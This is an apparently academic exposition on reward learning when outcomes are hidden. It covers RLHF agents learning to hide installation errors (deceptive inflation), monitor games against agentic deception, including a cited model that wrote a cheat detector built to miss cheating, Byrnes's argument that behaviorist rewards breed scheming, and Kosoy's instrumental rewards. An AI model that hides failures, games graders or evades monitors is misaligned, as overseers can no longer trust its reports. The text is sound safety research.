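In the paper's main example, an agent installs software on a user's computer. It first installs graphics card drivers, for a reward of 1. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, a package that lets programs use the card for general computing. Success adds 10 and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also run the installation with a setting that discards error messages. The person dislikes hidden failures more, so hiding a failure subtracts a further $r$, which is 1 in the figures below.

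The person sees only the log. A successful installation appears in it either way, but a hidden failure leaves the same log as stopping after the drivers. Let $p_H$ be the probability she gives to a hidden failure when she sees that log. If $p_H = 0.5$, she rates the log $-2$, the average of $1$ and $-5$. A log with a visible error gets $-4$, so the agent does better by hiding the error.

| Policy after installing the drivers | True return, success rate 0.5 | Apparent return, $p_H = 0.5$ | True return, success rate 0.1 | Apparent return, $p_H = 0.9$ |
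|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 1 | −2 | 1 | −4.4 |
| Install and log any error | 3.5 | 3.5 | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Install and hide any error | 3 | 4.5 | −3.4 | −2.86 |

If the installation works half of the time, honest logging is the best policy, but RLHF selects the policy that hides errors. This is deceptive inflation, with an average overestimate of 1.5. It occurs even though the person already thinks a silent log is as likely as not to hide a failure. RLHF selects honest logging only if she puts that probability above $5/(5+r)$, or about 0.83.

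Greater suspicion does not help if the installation works only one time in ten. The agent should then stop after the drivers, but stopping looks like a hidden failure to a suspicious person. With $p_H = 0.9$, RLHF leads to overjustification by selecting an honest attempt that will probably fail, because the visible error proves that the agent hid nothing. With $p_H$ below 0.83, RLHF instead selects the policy that hides errors. Lang and colleagues show that no level of suspicion leads standard RLHF to the right policy when the success rate is above zero but below one third.

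The grader misjudges the return because her belief stays the same when the agent's policy changes. If she knew the policy and reasoned perfectly, she would make no error on average. For example, if she knew that the agent always hides its errors, she would rate every silent log at $-5$, and the apparent return of that policy would fall from 4.5 to its true value of 3.

Lang and colleagues checked the predictions with a simulated person. They fitted a reward function to her choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of possible trajectories, then computed the best policy for it. As they varied $r$ and $p_H$ at a success rate of one half, the best policy switched from hiding errors to logging them at exactly the values given by the formula. In a second example, the results differed from the theory in four settings. The simulated person behaves as the model assumes, so the experiment confirms the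 algebra and the learning procedure but provides no evidence about real graders.

### When a model of the grader is enough

An algorithm that knows the person's beliefs can try to work back from her ratings to the true return. This succeeds in Lang and colleagues' second example, where an agent installs the programming language Python and may then add NumPy, a library for numerical work. The default setting logs only errors, so a successful installation of NumPy looks the same as stopping after Python. A more detailed setting would record the success, but the person dislikes long logs. If she sees a silent log and believes with probability 0.9 that NumPy was installed, standard RLHF teaches the agent to skip NumPy and be credited for installing it. If that probability is 0.1, the agent learns to install NumPy and produce the long log.

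A silent installation is really worth 5 more than stopping. In this example, the person's ratings of unambiguous logs are enough to determine the value of stopping. With trust at 0.9, she rates the silent log 4.5 above that value. Dividing 4.5 by 0.9 gives the correct difference of 5, and the agent learns to install NumPy with the default setting.

The same method fails in the CUDA example because a *successful* installation looks the same whether or not the agent discarded errors. Success is worth 11 in either case. Suppose the person thinks the two cases are equally likely when she sees a success. Her ratings would be the same if success were worth 111 with errors discarded and $-89$ with errors logged, since the average is still 11. An algorithm that learns those values will teach the agent to discard errors, and more comparisons will not correct the mistake.

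By Lang and colleagues' Theorem 5.2, the feedback in all such cases determines $G$ up to a constant and an element of the *ambiguity*, $\ker \mathbf{B} \cap \operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$. The kernel $\ker \mathbf{B}$ contains every change to the returns that averages to zero under the person's beliefs, whatever she observes. The image $\operatorname{im} \mathbf{\Gamma}$ contains every return function that some reward on single states can produce. If the two sets share only the zero function, the feedback determines $G$ up to a constant, and small errors in the assumed beliefs cause only small errors in the result.

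Lang and colleagues tried two settings for each of their two examples. Standard RLHF never found the best policy, while the version that modelled the person's beliefs found it in three of the four settings. Their theory predicts ambiguity in one of those three as well, and they attribute that success to luck. Modelling beliefs can also give worse results than standard RLHF. In one case they construct, some of the return functions that fit the feedback lead to worse policies. The belief matrix is also hard to specify in practice, because nobody has beliefs about every detail of a complex environment. They suggest instead modelling what people expect about the features that matter to them.

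*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) develops this suggestion. It replaces the full matrix with models that an algorithm can query about particular observations and trajectories. The simplest case is ordinary RLHF, except that the reward model receives only the observations the person saw during training. If it received full trajectories, it would learn to attach her rating of a silent log to the hidden failure behind it. *RLHS* (2025) instead shows the person a simulation of the consequences before she gives feedback.

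In *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) cite a case in which a commercial language model, asked to write a detector for cheating, wrote a plausible one that it had designed to miss subtle cheating. They add a second grader, a monitor that reads the agent's entire trajectory and writes a critique, which a verifier then checks. The monitor gains $c$ for exposing real deception, gets nothing for correctly reporting that there was none, and loses $c$ for making a false accusation or missing real deception. The agent loses $\lambda$ times whatever the monitor gains.

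Li and colleagues prove that if the verifier makes no mistakes and the expected penalty exceeds what a deceptive policy gains from the evaluator's errors, then at every equilibrium the monitor reports correctly and the agent does not deceive. A verifier whose expected score is off by less than $c/2$ is also sufficient if the penalty meets a stricter condition. In the CUDA example with a success rate of one half, the hiding policy gains 1.5 from the person's errors and conceals a failure half of the time, so a penalty above 3 per hidden failure makes the expected penalty exceed that gain.

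They tested the method on language models with four to eight billion parameters, in role-play, question answering with a search tool, and a simulated web shop. It reduced deception in role-play by 26.0% more than the strongest alternative, and still helped when the monitor was weaker than the agent. These results are encouraging for tasks with a complete record, such as a full list of the commands an agent ran. If a hidden outcome left no trace in the trajectory, the monitor would have no more information about it than the person with the log.

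### Rewards that depend on thoughts

In *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*, Steven Byrnes (2025) doubts that better monitoring of behaviour can ever be enough. He calls a reward function *behaviorist* if it depends only on an agent's externally visible behaviour or on the state of the world. Almost every reward function in the literature fits this description, including game scores and the learned rewards of RLHF.

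Byrnes argues that a penalty for lying is in practice a penalty for getting caught. An agent learns a rule partly by breaking it, and no grader catches every breach. Training therefore reinforces "follow the rules unless you can get away with it" more consistently than "follow the rules", so the agent ends up with the former motive. Byrnes expects this motive to spread from trivial cases to serious ones, until the agent acts cooperatively while it looks for a chance to copy itself onto the internet and gather power. He doesn't think fake opportunities to misbehave would fix this, just as failed escape attempts teach a prisoner which exits have guards but don't stop him from leaving if a riot opens the gates.

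By this definition, a reward for the true state of the vase is also behaviorist, but under that reward a robot could not break the vase without being penalized. The argument therefore concerns reward signals that someone has to compute from what they can detect. It has not been backed by an experiment, and Byrnes applies it mainly to a type of AI that nobody has built, which would learn and plan by methods like those of the human brain. He extends it to language models only if reinforcement learning comes to account for most of their ability.

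One commenter replied that training rewards an agent only for results within some limited period, so a slow plan to gather power would go unrewarded. The commenter thought this supported "this might happen" rather than "this is doomed". Byrnes answered that people make plans that go far beyond anything they have been rewarded for, such as his ten-year-old son's plan for a thirty-year career. The commenter also objected that AI assistants that help with the grading need not be perfect, as long as the agent can't systematically exploit their mistakes. Byrnes rewrote that part of the post and now grants that such assistants might keep a comparably powerful agent from drifting too far, but he still expects the agent to want to break the rules whenever it is sure of success.

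One commenter proposed that a reward function should mark down any outcome whose value is uncertain, for example by five standard deviations. Lang and colleagues' example shows how this can backfire, because a grader who assumes the worst when a log shows nothing pushes the agent to make pointless attempts that at least leave a record. The commenter says the agent should first find a safe way to reduce the uncertainty, but this works only where such a way exists.

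Byrnes himself hopes to use rewards that depend on what the agent is thinking. His later post *Reward Function Design* (2025) explains the idea with a spider. If an animal's reward function penalises only the sight of a spider, the animal can close its eyes and feel better, although the spider is still there. Closing its eyes no longer helps if a predictor, which learned from visible spiders what a spider is like, also sends a real penalty when the animal believes one is nearby.

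A predictor that kept learning would soon stop responding to thoughts of unseen spiders, because those thoughts never come with the sight of one. Byrnes suggests that human compassion avoids this because the brain updates its detector of other people only when the senses show that someone is there. When nobody is there, the detector stops learning but still responds to thoughts of people. He gives this as part of the reason he would refuse to destroy a planet of happy aliens for a cup of bubble tea, even if the aliens were forever out of sight and nobody would ever know.

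Another commenter asked whether the original argument applies equally to an imperfect reward on thoughts, since an agent might learn to fake the internal signs of sincerity. Byrnes partly agreed, and pointed out that the argument applies in full to a reward for curiosity, which isn't behaviorist either. The same objection seems to apply to a detector that has stopped learning. If a person comes to think of distant victims in terms the detector doesn't recognise, she will feel nothing when she harms them.

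## Two states that no experiment can tell apart

The hidden outcomes in the earlier cases all leave some trace. The robot can open the cupboard, and a user whose CUDA installation failed will find out when she tries to run something on her graphics card. Kosoy begins her theory of imperceptible rewards with an outcome that leaves no trace, no matter what the agent does or how long it waits.

### Three states and one observation

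The example has a starting state $s_0$ with a reward of 1/2, a bad state $s_-$ with a reward of 0, and a good state $s_+$ with a reward of 1. The agent has two actions, $a_-$ and $a_+$. Its sensors have only one possible output, which Kosoy writes as $\bot$. The agent knows all this, but not which of two transition kernels is true.

| Hypothesis | Action $a_+$ leads to | Action $a_-$ leads to |
|---|---|---|
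| $T_+$ | $s_+$, reward 1 | $s_-$, reward 0 |
| $T_-$ | $s_-$, reward 0 | $s_+$, reward 1 |

The actions have these effects in every state. The agent should take $a_+$ at every step if $T_+$ is true and $a_-$ at every step if $T_-$ is true.

After any number of steps, the agent's history is a list of its own actions with $\bot$ after each one. By Bayes' rule, the odds between the hypotheses are the prior odds multiplied by the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the observations. Both hypotheses gave $\bot$ a probability of 1 every time, so

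$$\frac{P(T_+ \mid h)}{P(T_- \mid h)} = \frac{\zeta(T_+)}{\zeta(T_-)} \times \frac{1 \cdot 1 \cdots 1}{1 \cdot 1 \cdots 1} = \frac{\zeta(T_+)}{\zeta(T_-)}.$$

The agent's actions are not evidence either, because it chose them based only on its history. An agent that considers the two states equally likely at the start will still consider them equally likely after a million steps, whatever actions it takes.

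The agent knows the reward of each state but not which action leads to which state. If we swap the names $s_+$ and $s_-$ in the second row of the table, that row has the same transitions as the first, with the rewards of the two states exchanged. The agent therefore has the same problem as one that knows where each action leads but not which state is good.

### Rewarding the agent for its expectations

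One way to avoid a hidden reward is to replace it with its expected value given what the agent has done and seen. Kosoy calls this the *perceived effective reward*. For a history $h$ of $n$ steps it is

$$ER(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(T,R) \sim \zeta}\left[R(s_n) \mid h\right],$$

where the prior $\zeta$ may cover unknown reward functions as well as unknown transition kernels. $ER$ is a history-based reward function of the same form as Hibbard's equation 4, and the formula $0.9^n$ for the vase is a simple case of it. In Kosoy's example with equal priors, $ER$ is 1/2 after every history. At the start this is just the reward of $s_0$, and from then on it is the average of 0 and 1.

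The replacement does not change the expected utility of any policy. To see why, fix a policy and consider all the ways the first $n$ steps might go, in all the environments that the prior allows. Sort them into groups according to the history the agent ends up with. Within each group, $ER(h)$ is by definition the average of the true reward $R(s_n)$. Averaging over the groups, each weighted by its probability, gives the overall average of the true reward:

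$$\mathbb{E}[ER(h_n)] = \sum_h P(h)\, \mathbb{E}[R(s_n) \mid h] = \mathbb{E}[R(s_n)].$$

This holds at every step, so it also holds for the discounted sum. A Bayesian agent that picks the policy with the highest expected utility can use either reward, and nobody could tell which from its behaviour.

Kosoy adds that a general-purpose learning algorithm may need much more computation with $ER$, because such an algorithm does not exploit the function's special form.

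### What happens to the regret

The replacement does change Bayesian regret, because it affects the reference agent that knows the true environment. Let $\gamma$ be 0.9 and let the two hypotheses be equally likely. Every policy gets 1/2 at the start and an average of 1/2 at each later step, so its expected total is $0.5/(1 - 0.9) = 5$. The reference agent gets 1/2 at the start and 1 at every later step, a total of $0.5 + 0.9/0.1 = 9.5$. Every policy therefore has a regret of 4.5.

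Under the perceived effective reward, each policy still earns 5. The reference agent now also earns 5, because $ER$ is 1/2 after every history, so the regret is 0. The reference agent knows how to reach $s_+$ and could go there at every step, but doing so no longer increases its reward, because $ER$ is higher only after a history that would lead someone with the original prior to expect a good state.

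With unequal priors, the agent's choice of action affects $ER$. For example, if $T_+$ has a prior probability of 0.8, $ER$ is 0.8 after $a_+$ and 0.2 after $a_-$.

| Policy | Expected total | Regret under the true reward | Regret under $ER$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always $a_+$ | 7.7 | 1.8 | 0 |
| Toss a coin at every step | 5 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Always $a_-$ | 2.3 | 7.2 | 5.4 |

Each policy's regret falls by 1.8, so their order stays the same. This holds in general because the replacement doesn't change the expected utilities, only the total that regret compares them with. The missing 1.8 is what the agent loses by not knowing the hidden state, which is what a theory of learning needs to measure. A designer who looked only at the last column would think that an agent that always takes $a_+$ had nothing left to learn, even though that agent earns 0.5 out of a possible 9.5 if $T_-$ is true.

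### No traps, and still nothing to learn

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, gives the usual criterion for learning, which is that regret must grow more slowly than the length of time the agent plans for. With discounting, that length is roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$. Multiplying the regret by $1-\gamma$ puts it on a scale from 0 to 1, and the problem is learnable if some choice of policies brings this *normalised* regret down to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. For the example with equal priors it is

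$$(1-\gamma)\left[\left(\frac{1}{2} + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right) - \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right] = \frac{\gamma}{2}.$$

This is 0.45 when $\gamma$ is 0.9 and 0.495 when $\gamma$ is 0.99, and it tends to 1/2 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. An agent that cares about the distant future has more time to learn, but here the extra time doesn't help, and the agent still loses about half of what it could have had.

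The hidden-reward example has no traps, which are the usual source of failures of this kind. Both actions work in every state, so after a wrong choice the agent can reach the good state in one step, and it loses at most one reward from a single mistake.

Kosoy's example is the same problem as the two levers in the opening section, only one of which gives a reward, except that the rewards are hidden. The only other difference is the 1/2 at the start.

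| Version of the problem | Regret at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Normalised regret at $\gamma = 0.9$ | Limit as $\gamma \to 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent sees its rewards and can switch levers | 0.45 | 0.045 | 0 |
| The agent sees its rewards, but the wrong lever jams both | 4.5 | 0.45 | 1/2 |
| The agent can switch levers but never sees a reward | 4.5 | 0.45 | 1/2 |

The agent's loss is the same whether the levers jam or the rewards are hidden. When the levers jam, one pull shows the agent which lever was right, but it can't use this knowledge if it chose wrongly. When the rewards are hidden, it could use the knowledge at any time but never gets it.

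Theorists commonly deal with traps in two ways, neither of which helps here. One is to divide time into episodes and return the agent to its starting state after each, but a reset only lets Kosoy's agent try its two actions again and see $\bot$ each time. The other is to assume that there are no traps, but Kosoy's example already has none.

Kosoy's earlier essay *dimensional regret without resets* gives a regret bound under the second assumption for agents that can see the state. The bound applies to problems with finitely many states and actions in which no event can reduce the value available in the long run. Some choice of policies then keeps the normalised regret below a constant times $\sqrt{(1-\gamma)\ln\frac{1}{1-\gamma}}$, which goes to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. The constant depends partly on the *bias span*, roughly the difference in total future reward between starting in the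 best state and starting in the worst. In the three-state example the bias span is 1, the difference between a reward of 1 now and a reward of 0 now. The example therefore meets every condition for the bound except that the agent cannot see the state, and this alone makes it unlearnable.

The same limit appears in research on monitored Markov decision processes, in which the agent sees the state but not always the reward. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls a problem "hopeless" if its rewards are never observable. According to *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes*, if the agent can never observe even one reward, it is no longer guaranteed to converge to the best policy. The paper adds that such gaps can have ordinary causes, such as sensors that cover only part of a site or human supervisors who are never available in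 the evening.

It proposes planning as if every reward the agent can never observe had the lowest possible value. Suppose an agent can choose between a visible reward of 0.3 and a hidden one that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. An agent following this rule takes the 0.3, while one that maximises expected utility takes the hidden reward, which is worth 0.5 on average. The rule makes sense for a designer who fears the worst about places she can't monitor. But it gives no reason to prefer either action in Kosoy's example, because both then count as 0.

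### Giving up the preference or the guarantee

Kosoy concludes that the reward function is at fault because it gives the states $s_-$ and $s_+$ different rewards although there is no observable difference between them. She compares this to a version of Alice who cares about an undetectable Flying Spaghetti Monster instead of about people in Africa. She proposes attaching rewards to instrumental states, which consist only of observable consequences, instead of to labels in a model.

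This rule treats all three states in the example as one, because each produces $\bot$ forever. They must have the same reward, so every policy is optimal and the regret is 0. The rule removes the difficulty by excluding the preference that caused it, so an agent built this way cannot prefer $s_+$ to $s_-$, even if one of them contains something that matters a great deal.

A commenter who uses Kosoy's terms defends the philosophical view behind this in the discussion of *A simple sketch of how realism became unpopular*. On this view, "refrigerators exist" means that I have a predictive model I trust, that the model lets me say which refrigerators there are in each state of the environment, and that the environment probably contains at least one now. If existence means only this, it is hard to see what could make $s_+$ rather than $s_-$ the true state, since exchanging them changes no prediction.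 Another commenter replied that anyone who cares about what is really real should reject such a view at once.

The instrumentalist commenter's own argument is less restrictive than this exchange suggests. It takes the designer's choice of reward function as given, so it can't show that a designer would be wrong to choose one that distinguishes $s_+$ from $s_-$. The commenter holds that whether an AI's model should be about things outside the AI depends on the reward function its designer wants. Good predictions are enough if the reward depends only on the history, but if the designer wants the AI to care about particular objects, its model has to be about those objects too.

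The alternative is to keep the preference and accept that no agent can learn to satisfy it. The preference ranks the states consistently, and together with a prior it gives every policy an expected utility, so nothing in the example makes it incoherent. An agent that gives $T_+$ a probability of 0.8 has a reason to take $a_+$, and expects to get 7.7 by doing so. Steven Byrnes's refusal to destroy a planet of happy aliens, even if he could never observe them, is a preference of this kind, and most people would not call it confused.

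Under this response, the agent's prior permanently determines its behaviour, because experience can't correct it. An agent that starts with a probability of 0.8 for $T_+$ and one that starts with 0.2 will always take opposite actions, and neither will see any evidence against its choice. Their designer has to get the prior right without any way to test it. Kosoy considers this option when she discusses agents that may be destroyed, and allows unobservable rewards once the designer gives up on learnability. She regards this as a serious drawback, because maximising expected utility under a prior guarantees nothing in any specific environment and is computationally intractable.

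Her example shows that a theory with learning guarantees has to exclude such rewards, but not that they are as empty as a concern for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. The monster makes no difference to anything, whereas the formal condition requires only that $s_+$ and $s_-$ make no difference to what *this* agent can observe. Suppose an engineer adds a lamp that lights up whenever the state is $s_+$. The agent now needs one step to find the right action, and $s_+$ and $s_-$ become different instrumental states with different permissible rewards. A designer who controls the sensors can take this as a reason to install the lamp. But if someone cares about the distant aliens and can't install one, the example gives them no reason to stop caring.

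## A hidden outcome that an experiment could reveal

In the three-state example, the agent fails because it is supposed to care about a difference that nothing could detect. Someone could check most hidden outcomes, however, although checking takes time and may spoil the outcome. Kosoy illustrates this with Clippy, an imaginary agent from writing on AI safety that wants as many paperclips as possible to exist.

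Clippy has a closed box containing scrap metal, mechanical arms that can bend the scrap into shape, and a few mice that run about and wreck things. Clippy controls the arms with levers on the outside. Pulling a lever makes sounds that give Clippy some information about what is happening inside, but not enough to be sure. The box also has a window with a shutter. Opening the shutter lets Clippy see the metal's shape, but also makes the arms move chaotically and ruin that shape. Clippy can't control the arms again until it closes the shutter.

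Suppose Clippy needs nine pulls to make a paperclip and a tenth step to look at it. If the reward is 1 whenever the window shows a paperclip and 0 otherwise, Clippy can earn it at most once in ten steps, and it destroys a paperclip each time. If the reward is 1 whenever the box *contains* a paperclip, Clippy does better by keeping the shutter closed and using its pulls to repair what the mice damage. It should open the shutter only when it has something to learn about the levers or the mice, so once it has mastered the levers, it earns almost all of its reward while the shutter is closed.

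A designer could write this reward as a function of the hidden state in a POMDP, but she would then have to list the possible states of the box, and the list might include states that no experiment can tell apart. Kosoy avoids both problems by building the states out of observations.

### States made of predictions

A simpler box has two levers and no window. The left lever taps the tray where a finished paperclip should be, and the right lever taps the waste bin. A tap clangs if it hits metal and is silent otherwise. What Clippy could learn about this box from a single pull depends only on the probability $p$ of a clang after the left lever and the probability $q$ of a clang after the right lever. The pair $(p, q)$ is a one-step *instrumental state*, and the possible pairs fill a square. At the corner $(1, 0)$, the left lever is certain to clang and the right lever is certain not to. At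 the centre, $(0.5, 0.5)$, each lever is as likely to clang as not. Two boxes with different machinery but the same $p$ and $q$ are in the same one-step state.

A two-step state also covers what Clippy could learn from a further pull. For each lever, it contains the probability of a clang and two one-step states, one that follows a clang and one that follows silence. That makes five numbers for each lever and ten in all. A three-step state needs 42. In general, a state for $n+1$ steps contains, for each action, a probability distribution over the observations and an $n$-step state for each observation that can occur.

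Mixtures of these states need some care. Suppose there are two boxes with one lever each. Box A clangs on the first pull with probability 0.9 and on every later pull for certain. Box B clangs on the first pull with probability 0.1 and never again. If Clippy is equally likely to get either box, the chance of a clang on the first pull is 0.5. After a clang, Clippy has box A with probability 0.9, so the chance of a second clang is also 0.9. Averaging the two states that follow a clang would wrongly give 0.5, because it ignores that the clang makes box A more likely. Averaging the probabilities of whole sequences gives the right answer. Two clangs in a row have probability 0.9 with box A and 0 with box B, which averages to 0.45, and $0.45/0.5 = 0.9$. Kosoy therefore stores each later state together with the probability of reaching it. An even lottery between two instrumental states is then the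 point halfway between them.

If we drop the last step from a three-step state, a two-step state remains. An *infinite* instrumental state is a sequence of states, one for each length, that agree with each other in this way. It gives the probability of every finite sequence of observations under every possible course of action, which, as Kosoy points out, completely describes an environment. The state of the box is the environment an agent would face if it started work on the box now. Kosoy proves that two instrumental states are identical if they give the same probabilities under every policy, so any two different states differ in the probability of something an agent could observe.

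Every state in a POMDP corresponds to one instrumental state, which we can find by calculating what the agent would see from there. In the cleaning robot example, a whole vase behind a shut door and a broken vase behind the same door correspond to different instrumental states, because the robot would see either a vase or shards if it opened the door. A reward on instrumental states therefore defines a reward on the states of any POMDP with the same actions and observations, including POMDPs the designer never thought of.

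### Why the reward must be affine

Kosoy defines an *instrumental reward function* as a continuous affine function of the infinite instrumental state. ("Instrumental" does not have the sense here that it has for Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, who study rewards that mix what a person wants for its own sake with what she wants only as a means.) A function $R$ is affine if the value of a mixture is the mixture of the values:

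$$R(\lambda \mu + (1-\lambda)\nu) = \lambda R(\mu) + (1-\lambda) R(\nu) \quad \text{for } 0 \le \lambda \le 1.$$

On the square this means that $R = a + bp + cq$ for some constants $a$, $b$ and $c$.

Suppose a designer chooses $R = pq$ because she wants both levers to clang. Someone tosses a fair coin and gives Clippy a box in state $(1,1)$ if it lands heads and a box in state $(0,0)$ if it lands tails. The reward is 1 for heads and 0 for tails, so the lottery is worth 0.5. But whichever lever Clippy pulls, it hears a clang half of the time, just as it would with a box in state $(0.5, 0.5)$. The formula gives that box a reward of $0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.25$. Clippy would have to value the lottery twice as highly as the box, although it could not learn from a single pull which one it had.

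A lottery between $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$ makes the problem worse, because it also gives each lever an even chance of a clang but is worth 0 under $R = pq$. The problem arises because the centre of the square is the midpoint of both diagonals. It could not arise in this form if Clippy had only one lever. Every one-step state would then be a mixture of certain outcomes in exactly one way, and the designer could freely choose the value of each certain outcome. With two levers, the values of three corners determine the value of the fourth.

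Kosoy values a lottery at its average because of a theorem by von Neumann and Morgenstern. They proved that if an agent's preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions, the agent acts as if it were maximising an expected value. A designer could reject those conditions, but she would then also have to give up the reinforcement learning practice of ranking policies by their expected return.

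Clippy can still want both levers to clang if it can pull both. Suppose the reward is the probability of hearing two clangs when it pulls the left lever and then the right one, and neither pull affects the other. The lottery between $(1,1)$ and $(0,0)$ now has reward 0.5, and a box in which each lever has an independent even chance of clanging has reward 0.25, as the designer wanted. These rewards no longer conflict because the lottery and the box are different two-step states. The new reward is affine in the two-step state, even though it equals $pq$ for a box with independent levers. The possible experiments determine what a designer can reward, and a second pull lets her reward a combination that a single pull can't detect.

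The requirement that $R$ be continuous means that predictions for a long enough stretch of time determine the reward to within any given margin. Suppose a box has one lever and the reward is the probability that it *ever* clangs. A box that first clangs on the millionth pull has a reward of 1, while a box that never clangs has a reward of 0, although their first 999,999 pulls are identical. The first clang could come arbitrarily late, so no finite set of predictions determines the reward, even approximately, and continuity excludes this function. The designer could instead use a reward of $2^{-N}$, where $N$ is the number of the pull that first produces a clang. This reward is nearly the same for the two boxes.

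### Experiments that are certain to end

Kosoy also gives a second definition of an instrumental reward function, which starts from an experiment. A *terminable policy* is a policy that can choose to stop instead of taking another action, and that stops sooner or later with probability 1 in every possible environment. "Pull the lever ten times, then stop" is terminable. "Pull the lever until it clangs" is not, because in a silent box it would go on forever. When the policy $\pi$ stops, a bounded function $r$ assigns a score to the history $h$ of the experiment. The average score depends on the instrumental state $\mu$ in which the experiment began:

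$$R_{\pi,r}(\mu) = \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \mu\pi}[r(h)],$$

where $\mu\pi$ is the distribution over histories that results from following $\pi$ in $\mu$.

By her Theorem 1, the two definitions are equivalent. In one direction, the average score of any such experiment is a continuous affine function of the instrumental state, so no experiment with a single pull can have $pq$ as its average score. In the other direction, for every continuous affine reward with values between 0 and 1, there is a terminable policy and a scoring function, with scores between $-2$ and $2$, that together give an unbiased estimate of the reward.

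Take the reward $R = (1 + p - q)/2$, which is highest when the tray holds a paperclip and the bin is empty. Clippy can't measure both $p$ and $q$ with a single pull, but it can toss a coin to decide which lever to pull. Let $o$ be 1 for a clang and 0 for silence. Clippy scores $1/2 + o$ if it pulled the left lever and $1/2 - o$ if it pulled the right one. The average score is

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} + p\right) + \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{1}{2} - q\right) = \frac{1 + p - q}{2},$$

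as required. The table gives the possible results for a box with $p = 0.8$ and $q = 0.4$, whose true reward is 0.7. Its last column shows another way to score the same experiment, with $o$ for the left lever and $1 - o$ for the right.

| Lever | Sound | Probability | Score $1/2 \pm o$ | Score $o$ or $1-o$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Clang | 0.4 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Left | Silence | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Right | Clang | 0.2 | −0.5 | 0 |
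| Right | Silence | 0.3 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Average | | | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The reward always lies between 0 and 1, but two of the scores in the fourth column do not. They don't have to, because each score is one noisy result, and only the average over all possible results has to equal the reward. The last column shows that scores within the range also work here, with a variance of 0.21 instead of 0.56. With the wider scores, Clippy would therefore need more than two and a half times as many trials, each on a fresh box in the same state, to estimate the reward equally well.

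For rewards that depend on a fixed number of steps, Kosoy proves that the scores can always stay between 0 and 1. Her construction chooses each action with a probability proportional to how much the reward can vary with what follows that action. For $R = (3p + q)/4$, Clippy would pull the left lever with probability 3/4 and the right lever otherwise, scoring 1 for a clang and 0 for silence.

A reward that depends on the whole infinite future needs an experiment of random length. To measure the reward $2^{-N}$, Clippy tosses a coin before every pull. If it lands tails, the experiment ends with a score of 0. If it lands heads, Clippy pulls the lever, and a clang ends the experiment with a score of 1. Clippy gets as far as pull $N$ with probability $2^{-N}$, so the average score equals the reward, and the experiment takes at most one pull on average. The general proof also uses a random choice.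 It approximates $R$ with a reward that depends on finitely many steps, then adds a series of ever smaller corrections that involve longer and longer stretches of time. The experiment picks one term of this series at random and measures it. The range runs from $-2$ to $2$ because corrections can be negative and the score has to be scaled up, by a factor of less than 2, to make up for the terms left out. Kosoy says this range is not the best possible, and her later results only need it to be bounded.

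The theorem guarantees that the experiment will end, but for some rewards its expected length might have no upper limit. Kosoy shows that a limit exists if the influence of events $n$ steps ahead shrinks at least as fast as $\lambda^n$ for some $\lambda$ below 1.

For the box with the window, the experiment is to open the shutter, score 1 if a paperclip is in view, and stop. The score is evidence about the state when the experiment began, which is gone by the time Clippy gets the score. But by opening the shutter, Clippy can learn how the levers work and how much damage the mice do, which helps it judge later states without looking.

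### A picture in the window

An experiment's score can depend only on what the agent observes, so an instrumental reward does not by itself solve the problem of the delusion box. Suppose one lever pastes a picture of a paperclip on the inside of the glass. If the designer's experiment is a single look through the window, the reward is 1 at every step once the picture is up, whatever the mice do. A Clippy that maximises this reward would paste the picture and leave the scrap alone.

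The designer can choose a better experiment, because opening the shutter makes the arms ruin a real paperclip but leaves the picture unchanged. She could have Clippy look twice and score 1 only if it sees a paperclip the first time and bent metal the second. The picture would then score nothing. An instrumental reward can penalise any fake that some course of action would expose, but the designer has to choose an experiment that exposes it, either by anticipating the fake or by luck. If a fake would pass every possible test, the box with the fake and the box with the paperclip are in the same instrumental state, so the reward must be the same for both.

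### Rewards that need a memory

Clippy's record could help in that last case, because it shows whether Clippy pulled the lever that pastes the picture. Kosoy calls a reward *semi-instrumental* if it depends on both the history $h$ so far and the current instrumental state $\mu$. For each history, $R(h, \mu)$ must be continuous and affine in $\mu$. The designer could set the reward to 0 for every history in which Clippy has pasted the picture, and otherwise let it depend on what the window would show.

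By Theorem 1, a semi-instrumental reward corresponds to a family of experiments, with a policy $\pi_h$ and a scoring function $r_h$ for each history. The agent can estimate the reward only if it remembers which history it is in. Suppose a customer orders either round or square paperclips and then leaves for good, and the reward is 1 if the box contains a paperclip of the kind she ordered. If Clippy has a record of the order, it can open the shutter and compare the paperclip with the record. If it loses the record, it can still see the paperclip's shape but may have no way to find out whether she ordered that shape. An agent with no memory of the past could still run the experiment for an ordinary instrumental reward.

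The boundary between the two classes depends on the world as well as on the reward. If the customer stayed nearby and would repeat her order when asked, future observations could reveal the order. Clippy could then ask her, open the shutter and compare, so an instrumental reward would be enough. It would also be enough if Clippy could always look up a written copy of the order.

Semi-instrumental rewards include rewards that depend only on the history and rewards that depend only on the instrumental state. The second vase reward, which stays at 0 once any image has shown shards, depends only on the history. The third, which is 1 if the vase is whole, depends only on the instrumental state, because it equals the probability that opening the door would show a whole vase.

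### Predictive state representations

*Predictive Representations of State*, a 2001 paper by Littman, Sutton and Singh, defined states by future observations before Kosoy did. It proposed a type of model called a *predictive state representation*, or PSR, which is built from *tests*. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if the agent takes those actions. A PSR keeps the predictions for a small set of tests, which are enough to calculate the prediction for every other test. One motive was that hidden states are hard to learn from data, whereas an agent can compare predictions directly with what happens.

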